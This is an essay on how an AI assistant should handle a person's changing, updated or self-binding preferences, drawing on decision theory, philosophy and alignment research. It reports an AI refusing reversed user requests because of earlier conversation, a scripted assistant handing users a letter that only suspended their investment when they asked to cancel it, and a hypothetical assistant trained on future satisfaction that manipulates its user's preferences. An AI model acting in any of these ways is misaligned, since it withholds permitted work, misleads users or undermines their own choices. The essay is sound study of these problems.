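# Changing tastes and new information: how an AI should treat what a person wants, later wants, and wants to want

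## The problem: a person asks for one thing and later for another

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Most of its methods treat a person's wants as fixed. Developers work out what the person prefers and train the system to provide it. But people ask for one thing today and another tomorrow, and some also ask to be held to what they said earlier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

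Carroll and colleagues leave Alice's reason open. There are at least four possibilities.

She may have learned from a second test that the diagnosis was wrong, and that fast food was never as dangerous for her as she thought. She cares about her health as much as before, but an assistant that kept refusing would be enforcing a rule that no longer had a reason.

Her circumstances may have changed. Alice did have the condition and the rule made sense, but she has since started a medicine that prevents most of the damage. Here too the assistant has good reason to place the order.

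Over a year or so, Alice may have come to care less about avoiding illness and more about eating what she enjoys, even though her diagnosis stands and there is no new medicine. The right response is much harder to find in this case. She originally asked for refusals because she expected to make requests like this one, but she can now reply that it is her body and that she has changed her mind.

Or it is midnight and she is hungry. She still wants to be healthy, and at breakfast she will regret eating the burger. She made the rule for this situation, and this is where the assistant has the strongest reason to refuse.

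Alice types the same words in each case. An assistant that always follows her latest instruction will fail her at midnight, and one that always follows her original instruction will fail her after the second test. An assistant could ask her why she wants the food, but a hungry person may not give a reliable answer.

Researchers who collect people's judgements face the same ambiguity. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied how moral preferences shift over repeated sessions and found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of each case. An AI system should arguably follow their earlier answers if they had stopped weighing all the information in front of them, and their later answers if they had worked out what they thought, but the answers alone do not show which of these happened.

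Knowing why a person's wants changed does not always settle which of them an assistant should serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when wants change through learning, an assistant can aim at what the person would want with better information. When the person's values have shifted, by slow drift or by choice, the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones, and more information will not show which to serve. The Alice who has come to care less about health is in this position.

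### Terms

Psychologists distinguish a desire, which is for a single thing, from a preference, which compares alternatives. Alice may desire a burger and still prefer a salad. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses "preference" more broadly, for any mental process, reflective or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. This definition is useful here because it covers both Alice's considered rule and her midnight craving, and the problem is the conflict between them.

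A person has a fundamental preference when they want something for its own sake, not because of what they believe it leads to. Someone who likes the smell of coffee and can give no further reason has one. A derived preference follows from a person's fundamental preferences together with their beliefs. For example, a man who wants to take an umbrella usually wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain.

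These two terms help distinguish the ways a want can change. If the man reads a new forecast and leaves the umbrella at home, that is a preference update, in which new information changes a derived preference but not the fundamental ones. A preference change is a shift in the fundamental preferences themselves that no new information explains, as when a person who loved loud parties at twenty prefers quiet evenings at forty. A third possibility is a change of circumstances. Someone who wears a heavy coat in January and a light one in July has the same taste for comfort in both months and changes coats only because the weather has changed.

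Economists call it time inconsistency when a person plans one thing and then prefers another as the moment nears, without having learned anything new. Hunger at midnight is one example, and setting an alarm for six and then switching it off at six is another. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people put too much weight on immediate rewards, so the passage of time alone can reverse a choice. Bodily states such as hunger add to this effect by making people more impatient. The paper describes preferences as layered, with short-term wants at one level and goals, identity and values at others, and these layers can conflict at the same moment.

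People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, now or later. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he did not want it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. Alice's original instruction probably expresses a meta-preference too, since she wanted her concern for health to override her appetite. However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, meaning a preference about things other than preferences.

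A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's wants are formed or changed. A man may be willing to let a friend argue him out of eating meat, but object strongly if hidden advertising changed his mind instead. Franklin and colleagues see this idea in the European Union's draft AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

The last term, "reward function", comes from machine learning and means the numerical score that an AI system is trained to maximise. Developers often intend it to stand for a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would produce from how the person evaluates the system's possible actions at that time. Such a method picks up more than preferences. For instance, it may infer from a record of clicks that people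 prefer clickbait. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief or hunger should not generally count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate such things from preferences in practice. A reward function learned from Alice at midnight would therefore partly reflect her hunger.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists typically combine wants and beliefs by calculating expected utility. They assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the person wants it. To evaluate an option, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. They then recommend the option with the highest total.

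Suppose that Alice is choosing between a burger and a salad. The numbers that follow are invented. The pleasure of the burger is worth 10 to her, and the damage it does if she has the condition is worth −30, so that eating it while ill comes to −20. The salad is worth 4 whether she is ill or not. When Alice makes her rule, she thinks there is a 90% chance that she has the condition:

- Burger: 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −17
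- Salad: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4

She prefers the salad by a wide margin. A second test then lowers the chance of illness to 5%. The burger's expected utility is now 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, so she prefers the burger. Her utilities haven't changed, so this is a preference update. With these figures, she prefers the burger whenever the chance of illness is below 20%.

The other explanations of her request alter different parts of the sum:

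| Alice's situation | Chance of illness | Pleasure of burger | Harm if ill | Burger | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She makes the rule | 90% | 10 | −30 | −17 | 4 |
| The diagnosis was wrong | 5% | 10 | −30 | 8.5 | 4 |
| She takes a new medicine | 90% | 10 | −5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| She cares less about health | 90% | 10 | −5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| She is hungry at midnight | 90% | 35 | −30 | 8 | 6 |

The burger has the higher total in every row after the first. The medicine reduces what Alice's body suffers, while the change of heart makes her mind the same suffering less, yet both produce identical figures. A system that saw only her choices could not tell the two apart. Midnight hunger raises the pleasure of both meals for an hour or so. By breakfast the pleasure of the burger has returned to 10 and the total to −17, and Alice regrets the order.

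The calculation shows what Alice should choose given a set of utilities, but not whether the assistant should use the utilities she had when she made the rule, those she has at midnight or those she will have at breakfast. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out more generally that expected utility theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable to act on.

### Why an AI assistant raises the question more sharply

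A friend who heard Alice make her resolution could refuse to drive her to the burger restaurant. The friend would probably notice whether Alice was just hungry, and would have to face her annoyance the next day. The restaurant's staff sell her the burger without knowing about the resolution. An AI assistant may both know about the resolution, like the friend, and supply the food, like the restaurant.

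An AI assistant can serve one person for months and use what they told it earlier. According to OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can ask ChatGPT to remember details such as their dietary preferences. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so a remark about liking Thai food may affect its answer when the user later asks what to have for lunch.

An assistant with memory may hold on to what is out of date. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, described one companion that still brought up a cold from weeks before and another that kept treating a user as guarded after the user had started to speak openly. The opposite risk is that the assistant discards something the person wanted it to keep. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a learner who had asked for 60-minute study sessions asks for 120 minutes, and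 the assistant overwrites the old entry. That is plainly correct for the length of a study session, but an assistant that treated Alice's second request the same way would delete the one instruction she had designed to outlast such requests.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, found that current models differ widely in how they handle a reversal. Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the removal of a senior employee. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation, without saying what had changed. The models supplied a usable text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the resistance came from the earlier conversation.

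The resistance is hard to defend because the executive, unlike Alice, had never asked to be held to anything. Yang also describes a public report from a programmer whose situation was closer to Alice's. The programmer wanted to learn how a project fitted together and told an assistant at the outset not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined because of the earlier instruction, and the programmer was delighted. This is a single report, and people may be more likely to post about a refusal that pleased them, but it shows that at least some users want an assistant to keep following an early instruction even when a later one conflicts with it.

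An assistant also acts on the person's behalf. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page for its phone assistant, lists "Order pizza for delivery" as an example. Gemini works through the food app in the background, and the user completes the final step, such as placing the order. That step gives the user a chance to catch mistakes, but people do not always catch them. In another of Yang's experiments, 60 participants in a fictional investment scenario asked an assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant, whose replies were scripted, gave them a letter that only suspended it. Although the full text was on the screen, 45 participants sent the letter, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that their final decision was to cancel.

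Finally, an assistant can change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran argue that persistent, personalised AI systems inevitably help to shape people's preferences, because they affect what people notice and what they find easy to do. Food ordering already provides an opportunity for this influence. A co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash said that in a limited release of its new ordering chatbot, nearly half of the takeout orders placed through it came from people who had never ordered from the restaurant before (Fortune, 2026). Without a figure for ordinary orders, we cannot tell how much the chatbot contributed, and trying a new restaurant is not a change of taste. Still, a tool that recommends a large share of someone's meals has many chances to affect what they come to like.

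Carroll and colleagues extend Alice's case by supposing that developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original instruction and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Carroll and colleagues show formally that several common training objectives can reward this kind of influence. Another possible explanation of Alice's second request, then, is that her assistant has led her to want fast food.

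### Five views

Most of the answers that philosophers, economists and AI researchers have given to the question of which wants an assistant should serve fall into five groups. The first says the assistant should serve Alice's informed preferences, meaning what she would prefer if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well. The second says it should keep her earlier commitment, because people are entitled to precommitment, which means restricting or penalising their own later choices. The third gives authority to meta-preferences, so the assistant should follow whichever of her conflicting wants Alice wants to be moved by. The fourth treats Alice at different times as a series of selves, and has the assistant either serve one of them or weigh the interests of all. The fifth looks at how the change came about, and holds that a want Alice reached through her own reflection has a claim on the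 assistant that a want produced by manipulation lacks.

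## How to tell new information from a new taste

Whichever of these views an assistant follows, it first has to work out what kind of change has occurred. In expected utility terms, a preference update alters the person's probabilities, and a preference change alters their utilities.

Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, illustrate an update with a plate of sushi. Someone wants to eat it, then learns that the fish was old and no longer wants to. Their preference about eating it has reversed, but their preferences among fully described outcomes haven't changed. They still prefer fresh sushi to nothing, and nothing to old sushi.

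### One request with two explanations

Suppose that Nadia is planning Friday's dinner and her assistant will place the order. The numbers in her case are invented. Fresh fish is worth 10 to her, stale fish −10 and noodles 2. On Monday she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the restaurant's fish will be fresh:

- Fish: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0
- Noodles: 2

She asks for noodles. On Thursday she asks for fish instead. She may have read good reviews of the restaurant, which raised the chance of fresh fish to 0.8. Or she may have stopped minding stale fish, so that its utility has risen to 2:

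- New information: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6
- New taste: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

Fish is now worth 6 to her in both cases, so even the strength of her preference over noodles doesn't show whether her beliefs or her tastes changed. The assistant doesn't even know that strength, because her request shows only that fish is now worth more than 2 to her. That would be true if her utilities were the same and she now put the chance of freshness above 0.6, or if her beliefs were the same and her utility for stale fish were now above −6. Small changes in both could also be enough.

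The assistant can learn more by asking about each part of the sum separately. It can ask Nadia how likely she thinks the fish is to be fresh. Economists often use bets for this purpose, since people may take more care when money is at stake. Imagine a ticket that pays $10 if Friday's fish is fresh, whatever Nadia eats. Her liking for fish makes no difference to what the ticket is worth, so the price she would pay for it depends on her beliefs. (This assumes that the sum is small enough for her not to worry about the risk.)

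The assistant can learn about her utilities by asking her to choose between outcomes that are certain, so that probabilities don't affect her choice. For example, it can ask whether she would rather have fish she knows is stale or no dinner, where no dinner has a utility of 0.

| | Chance of fresh fish | Utility of stale fish | Value of fish | Price she would pay for the ticket | Stale fish or no dinner? |
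|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | $5 | No dinner |
| Thursday, new information | 0.8 | −10 | 6 | $8 | No dinner |
| Thursday, new taste | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | $5 | Stale fish |

However, "stale fish" may cover several outcomes. Suppose Nadia dislikes stale fish mainly because she thinks it has a 0.6 chance of making her ill. A stale meal is worth −18 to her if it makes her ill and 2 if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.6 × (−18) + 0.4 × 2 = −10. If she then learns that stale fish never makes anyone ill, its value rises to 2. She would accept the stale plate and still pay only $5 for the ticket, just as if her taste had changed, even though she has only learned something new.

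Lang and van der Torre make a similar point with their sushi example. Whether preferences among outcomes have changed depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the description mentions only eating, not freshness, the preference among outcomes itself seems to reverse. An assistant therefore has to keep asking Nadia why she no longer minds stale fish until her answers no longer depend on beliefs about what eating it leads to.

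### The averaging test

Those questions concern a change that has already happened. There is also a test for changes that a person sees coming. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, called it Desire Reflection. How much a person wants something now should equal the average of how much they expect to want it later, with each possible later value weighted by how likely they think it is. In symbols:

D₁(A) = E₁[D₂(A)]

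Here D₁(A) is how desirable option A is to the person now, D₂(A) is how desirable it will be to them later, and E₁ is the average weighted by their present beliefs. Arntzenius modelled the principle on a similar one for beliefs proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

The argument for deferring to your better-informed later self starts with a friend who shares all your beliefs and desires, then learns something that bears on your choice. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what it is, but can tell you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you clearly should take the advice. A later self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the same position as the friend.

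We can check the principle with Nadia's numbers. Suppose an inspector will publish a report on the restaurant's fish on Wednesday. On Monday, Nadia thinks a good report and a bad one are equally likely. A good report would raise her probability that the fish is fresh to 0.8, and a bad one would lower it to 0.2.

- Value of fish after a good report: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6
- Value of fish after a bad report: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6
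- Average: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0

The average must equal Monday's value. If p is the chance that the fish is fresh, then with her original utilities fish is worth 20p − 10. Nadia cannot know on Monday which way the report will move p, but the rules of probability require the average of p after the report to equal p now: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she expected the report to raise p on balance, she would already have reason to raise it. Since the value of fish is linear in p, its average must stay at 20 × 0.5 − 10 = 0.

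The test applies to each option separately, not to the value of having a choice. Nadia would choose fish, worth 6, after a good report and noodles, worth 2, after a bad one. That averages 4, which is better than settling for noodles on Monday. So waiting for information can be worthwhile even though she does not expect it to make fish more attractive on average.

Now suppose it is Monday, and Nadia is about to spend a few days with friends who will eat anything. She expects that by Friday she will no longer mind stale fish, but she still finds the idea of eating it disgusting. She does not want to eat it on Friday, even if she won't mind it by then.

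- Value of fish on Friday after a good report: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- Value of fish on Friday after a bad report: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6
- Average: 6

On Monday she values fish at 0, but she expects to value it at 6 later. The difference comes from the utility of stale fish, which she expects to rise by 12 and which counts for half the sum. The report adds nothing to the difference, because its effects cancel out.

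Arntzenius adds that a person with such a gap may lose money. Suppose you would pay 10 cents today to change Wednesday's orange juice to coffee, and you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. A trader could take both payments and leave you with orange juice. Arntzenius concedes that someone who expected this could refuse the first trade, but still finds the foreseeable switch worrying.

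### What the test can miss

A person can pass the averaging test even when her tastes are about to change. Suppose that no report is due and that Nadia thinks her new friends are as likely to make her like stale fish as to make her dislike it more. The utility of stale fish will become either 2 or −22, so fish will be worth either 6 or −6. The average is 0, as it was when she expected only to learn.

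Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, defends a stricter version that does not have this gap. Supposing that you will later want something to a certain degree, you should want it to that degree now:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

Nadia meets this condition if she is only waiting for the inspector's report. She will come to value fish at 6 only if the report is good, and if she assumes a good report, she already values fish at 6. She does not meet the condition if her friends may change her taste in either direction, because she would learn nothing about the fish from being told that she will come to value it at 6, and would still value it at 0. The drawback is that an assistant would have to ask her to reason about her own future reactions, which is harder than estimating an average.

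Both versions use the person's own beliefs, but an assistant may know more than the person does. Suppose Nadia's assistant has seen the restaurant's stock records and knows that Friday's fish will be fresh. By Nadia's figures, fresh fish gets a good report 80% of the time. The assistant can therefore expect her to value fish at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) = 3.6 on average once the report is out, compared with 0 on Monday. It can predict which way her valuation will move, even though nobody is manipulating her and her taste is stable. Whose beliefs supply the average therefore matters a great deal for AI learning rules built on the averaging idea.

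Forgetting and biased reasoning can also make the test fail. If a bad report came out last week, Nadia values fish at −6. If she expects to forget the report by Friday and return to even odds, she expects to value fish at 0. She may instead expect to be so hungry by Friday that she will read any report as a good one. Then the average is 6, the same as when she expects her taste to change. Schwarz's example of such a fault is a person who knows that a blow to the head will leave them believing that the Earth is flat, which is no reason to believe it now. A failed test therefore indicates something other than learning, but not necessarily a new taste.

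Decision theorists also disagree about whether the averaging version holds for a perfect learner whose choices are connected with what they later find out. Arntzenius uses a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about prediction. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in A if he predicted she would take only A, and nothing if he predicted she would take both.

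Under evidential decision theory, Mary's choice is evidence about what is in A, so taking A alone is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. But Mary knows that she will later see inside A, when she no longer remembers for certain what she chose. Whatever she sees, she will then prefer to have taken both, because that always adds $1. Under causal decision theory, only what her choice brings about matters, so taking both is better from the start and the theory passes the test. Arntzenius takes this as an argument for causal theories over evidential ones.

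Schwarz replies with a case that involves no predictor. A $1 ticket gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought it, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy the ticket, because she would then be a dollar richer. She could foresee this, and buying was still right. Schwarz concludes that rational people can break the averaging version, though Mary still satisfies the conditional one.

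The blog post *Regrets?* (2009) suggests that two attitudes are involved here, hoping and the kind of desire that guides action. Hoping plainly breaks the averaging rule, but the post finds no convincing argument yet that this kind of desire must obey it. Joyce (2012), himself a causal decision theorist, rejects the ban on foreseeable regret in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. He argues that in some unusual cases a rational person can choose what they know they will regret.

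The dispute does not arise in Nadia's case. Ordering the fish does not make it fresh, and it gives her no evidence about its freshness or what the report will show. Most everyday requests to an assistant are probably like hers in this respect.

### Could tastes be stable after all?

Some economists have doubted that we need the idea of a changing taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to look for a change in incomes or prices, including non-monetary costs. They offered this as a hypothesis that had been useful but could not be proved directly.

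Stigler and Becker treat the things people buy as ingredients. A person who listens to music wants what they call music appreciation, and produces it from time and skill. Listening builds the skill, so an experienced listener gets more appreciation from each hour than a beginner does, and therefore consumes more of it. To an observer, the person's taste for music seems to have grown, but on this account the person wanted appreciation just as much at the start.

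Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses can produce, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as this happens, the user takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though, as before, the underlying want hasn't changed.

Nadia's case could fit the same pattern. She may have learned which sauces make stale fish taste good. She always wanted a tasty meal, and this skill would let her get one from worse ingredients. It would raise the value of a stale plate from −10 to 2 without changing what she wants for its own sake.

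If all changes were like this, the hardest of Alice's cases would disappear. Her requests could change only because she had learned new facts, acquired new skills or faced new costs, not because she had come to care less about illness itself. Her earlier and later requests would serve the same fundamental preferences.

We can always redescribe a person's choices in this way, by adding a hidden good or splitting an outcome into finer ones until a single set of utilities fits everything they do. We could even say that Nadia always wanted to have stale fish from Thursday onwards but not before. None of her choices would contradict this, but nobody would believe it. So finding a description with constant tastes that fits her choices is not much evidence that her tastes were constant.

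Such a description is more credible when it also predicts something else. Stigler and Becker's theory of addiction implies, for instance, that a tax will have little effect on addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good and a larger effect on their use of a beneficially addictive one. But the heroin case could instead be explained by a change in taste. Heroin acts on the nervous system, which a person's wants depend on, so it would be surprising if years of use left every fundamental preference unchanged.

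Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give examples that are harder to explain without a change in taste. A businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences becomes close to a new neighbour of another race and gives up the racism. The businessman presumably knew before the crash that life is short, so learning that fact doesn't explain his decision. Dietrich and List grant that a theory with fixed preferences is elegant and simple, but they find it an unsatisfactory explanation of cases like these. Stigler and Becker seem to have given a good reason to look first for hidden information, skills and costs, but not to assume that these explain every change.

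Some experiences are hard to classify as either new information or a new taste. In *Preference Discovery*, an economic study of how people learn their own tastes, a woman who had misjudged how much she would like celeriac tries it and starts to eat more. The study treats her liking for it as already there, and the tasting as information about it. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a woman who prefers fish to soup. One day she has a delicious soup and discovers that it contains turmeric, a spice she had never heard of. From then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish. Cadilhac and colleagues count this as a change in her fundamental, or "intrinsic", preferences, though they accept that one could call it a discovery.

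The first woman had an opinion about celeriac, which experience corrected. The second could not have had an opinion about turmeric beforehand, or included it in an average of her expected future wants. A better way to tell whether either woman's taste changed is to ask whether she would have liked the food if she had tried it years earlier. If so, the experience revealed a taste she already had, and we can treat the result as an update. If she came to like the food only through repeated meals, her taste has changed.

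### Models with changing tastes

Cadilhac and colleagues also describe a smoker whose wants change in two stages. At first the smoker likes smoking but also wants a healthy life without nagging friends. The smoker decides that the healthy life matters more and stops, but still craves cigarettes. After some months the craving turns into an aversion, although the smoker has learned nothing new in that time. A model in which only beliefs change can describe the decision to quit for the sake of health, but it cannot describe the later loss of the craving.

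The philosopher Richard Bradley has developed models in which both beliefs and desires can change. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) treats preference change as "a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind", rather than as the automatic result of fixed desires and new information. In his most general model, a person revises the probabilities or utilities of some possibilities, and the rest of their preferences adjust to fit. The adjustment must not change how much a further detail adds once we take one of those possibilities as given.

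Suppose Nadia rates stale fish at −10 overall and stale fish with lemon at −8, so lemon adds 2. If she later rates stale fish at 2, her rating of stale fish with lemon rises to 4, without her having to reconsider every dish separately. An assistant could use the same reasoning to work out which of its other records about her taste in fish are now out of date.

Sven Ove Hansson, also a philosopher, proposed a model in 1995 that represents a person's preferences as a set of comparisons, without numbers. When one comparison changes, the person should keep the set consistent while changing as little of it as possible. Suppose Nadia ranks fresh fish above noodles and noodles above stale fish, then comes to prefer stale fish to noodles. She could rank fresh fish first, stale fish second and noodles third, which reverses one comparison, or she could move stale fish to the top, which reverses two.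 On Hansson's approach, she should choose the first ranking unless she also has a reason to reconsider fresh fish. The model can also add options that the person did not know about, such as soup with turmeric. However, it leaves out beliefs, as Cadilhac and colleagues point out, so it cannot represent the difference between Nadia's good reviews and her new taste.

Neither of these models gives a cause for the change. Dietrich and List come closer to one. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, such as a wine's colour, price and acidity. At any time only some of these dimensions motivate the person. The value of an option is the sum of its values on the dimensions that do:

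u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S

In this formula, S is the set of dimensions that currently motivate the person, x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j is the value the person gives to that position. Preferences change when a dimension enters or leaves S. The wine drinker may always have known that wines differ in acidity and only later come to care about acidity.

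Nadia's change of taste fits this model well. Suppose that she judges food by flavour and by whether it is clean and wholesome:

| | Flavour | Wholesomeness | Total when both matter | Total when only flavour matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale fish | 2 | −12 | −10 | 2 |
| Noodles | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After a few days with her friends, wholesomeness no longer motivates her, and the value of stale fish rises from −10 to 2. She still knows that stale fish is unwholesome. Dietrich and List think their account differs from learning partly because dimensions can stop motivating a person as well as start. In one of their examples, a poor person who grows rich stops caring about the features of policies that matter to the poor, but still remembers everything they knew about poverty.

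The model has its own limit, since the values v_j never change. It can represent Nadia ceasing to mind that food is unwholesome, but not coming to enjoy food because it is unwholesome. One could also object that the fixed values are themselves a kind of fundamental preference, and that the model only changes which of them are active. Bradley's model lets the values themselves change, but it explains less.

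None of these models determines whether a person should act on the later preference. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a man is excited about an expensive holiday and can book it now or wait until morning, when there is a 50% chance he will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, he is at a market where he thinks everything is overpriced. He can ignore the sellers, but if he listens, there is a 50% chance they will talk him into buying. Most people would advise him to wait in the first case and ignore the sellers in the second, yet both cases have the same standard decision tree. Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by his wish not to act on impulse, which is a preference about what sort of person to be, not about any of the final outcomes.

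### Changed circumstances and the wish for variety

Lang and van der Torre distinguish the sushi case from one about the weather, in which someone wants to go for a walk on a fine afternoon and then it starts to rain. The person who wanted sushi was wrong about the fish, whereas the walker was right about the weather, which then changed.

The same can happen to Nadia if the restaurant finds a better supplier on Wednesday. The chance of fresh fish may rise from 0.5 to 0.8, just as it did when she read the reviews. Her figures are identical in the two cases, but the cause of the change matters for an assistant that remembers her instructions. If the reviews corrected a mistake, her old instruction to avoid the fish never had a good basis and the assistant can delete it. If the supplier changed, the instruction was sound at the time, and it becomes sound again if the old supplier returns.

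Lang and van der Torre give another example where it is hard to separate circumstances from taste. A woman looking for a flat cares more about price than quality. She then wins ten million dollars in a lottery and cares more about quality. We can say her taste has changed, or that she has the same tastes and more money. They think the answer depends on whether we count the person as part of the world that has changed. The second description is more useful to an assistant helping her find a flat, because it also predicts what she will want if she loses the money.

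A person's recent past can count as a circumstance too. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short post on an online forum, gives the example of someone who wants an orange if, and only if, they have been eating apples all week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apple is worth 5, minus 1 for each apple already eaten that week, and an orange is always worth 3. The person starts the week preferring an apple, 5 to 3, and after three apples prefers an orange, 3 to 2. Their utilities have not changed, because each one is assigned to a fruit together with the week's history.

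Someone like this passes the averaging test because on Monday they already want Thursday's fruit to be an orange if they will have eaten three apples by then. Arntzenius similarly notes that Desire Reflection allows you to like bananas better today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow, but rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch when you know that tomorrow morning you will want an orange. Nadia failed the test because on Monday she objected to eating stale fish on Friday even if she would not mind it then. If she had cared only about enjoying the meal, she would have valued Friday's dinner by Friday's taste, and there would have been no gap.

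The forum post adds the case of a person who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly believes they will want apples again. If asked today which fruit they will want tomorrow, they would give the wrong answer. The post takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period instead of at a single moment. It also suggests that people may have a meta-preference that covers the case, such as a wish to be able to follow different tastes at different times.

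Conditional preferences bring back the problem with Stigler and Becker's approach, because we could redescribe any change of taste as a conditional preference. We could say that the person who loved loud parties at twenty and prefers quiet evenings at forty always preferred quiet evenings after twenty years of parties. Two kinds of evidence can help tell a real condition from an invented one. First, the taste for oranges goes away after a few days without apples, while the taste for quiet evenings would probably survive a year without parties. Second, if asked in advance, the apple eater would probably agree that they should have an orange after enough apples, but the twenty-year-old might well be appalled to hear about the quiet evenings.

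## The view that an AI should serve what a person would want if well informed

Fred wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses this story to argue that handing over box A would not really help Fred. Fred wanted the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known it was there.

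People can be mistaken about what they want, so an assistant that does exactly what a person asked may defeat the purpose of the request. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that a desire like hers is, in a sense, for the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. People may also not want something they would enjoy, as when someone with no desire for pineapple tastes it and loves it.

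If people's fundamental preferences are stable, most changes of mind are progress towards the same goal. Nadia's requests on Monday and Thursday are both attempts to get a dinner she will like, and she usually knows more when she makes the later one. The assistant therefore doesn't have to favor her earlier or later self.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that people who think our desires determine what is good for us have no reason to correct those desires. We repair a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and if it did, there would be nothing to repair. Sobel replies that the correction is meant to get the facts about the options right. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the tasters rinse their mouths between flavours and are equally hungry for each one. This gives them an accurate impression of each flavour without anyone having to know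 the right answer in advance.

### Brandt's test and Railton's advisor

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, to see which desires survive. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* discusses a twenty-year-old who wants to start smoking. He knows that at sixty he will be afraid of dying from lung cancer, but that is too far away for him to worry about. Dwelling on the facts might extinguish the desire, even though he learns nothing new. Brandt's test therefore holds the facts and the person's starting psychology fixed and lets the wants change.

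Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why other philosophers added an advisor to the view that what is good for a person is whatever they would want if fully informed. Suppose a labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems, and so wants to work on a hard problem. Working on that problem seems to have little to do with a good life for the actual labourer, who can't follow the proof.

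Peter Railton's solution, published in 1986, was to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want. The informed self knows everything relevant and reasons without error, but takes the labourer's actual situation and abilities as fixed.

Shemmer thinks this leaves out how the advisor should adjust the advice. Suppose the informed self has developed a taste for expensive wine, but knows that the actual self would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. To recommend a cheaper bottle, the advisor has to care about what is good for the actual self, which is what the theory was supposed to define. An AI developer might not need a definition of well-being, but would still have to decide what the simulated advisor should aim at.

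### Assistance games

AI researchers have a mathematical model with a similar structure. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Since the robot's reward depends on θ, the robot has a reason to find out what θ is, and the person has a reason to teach the robot.

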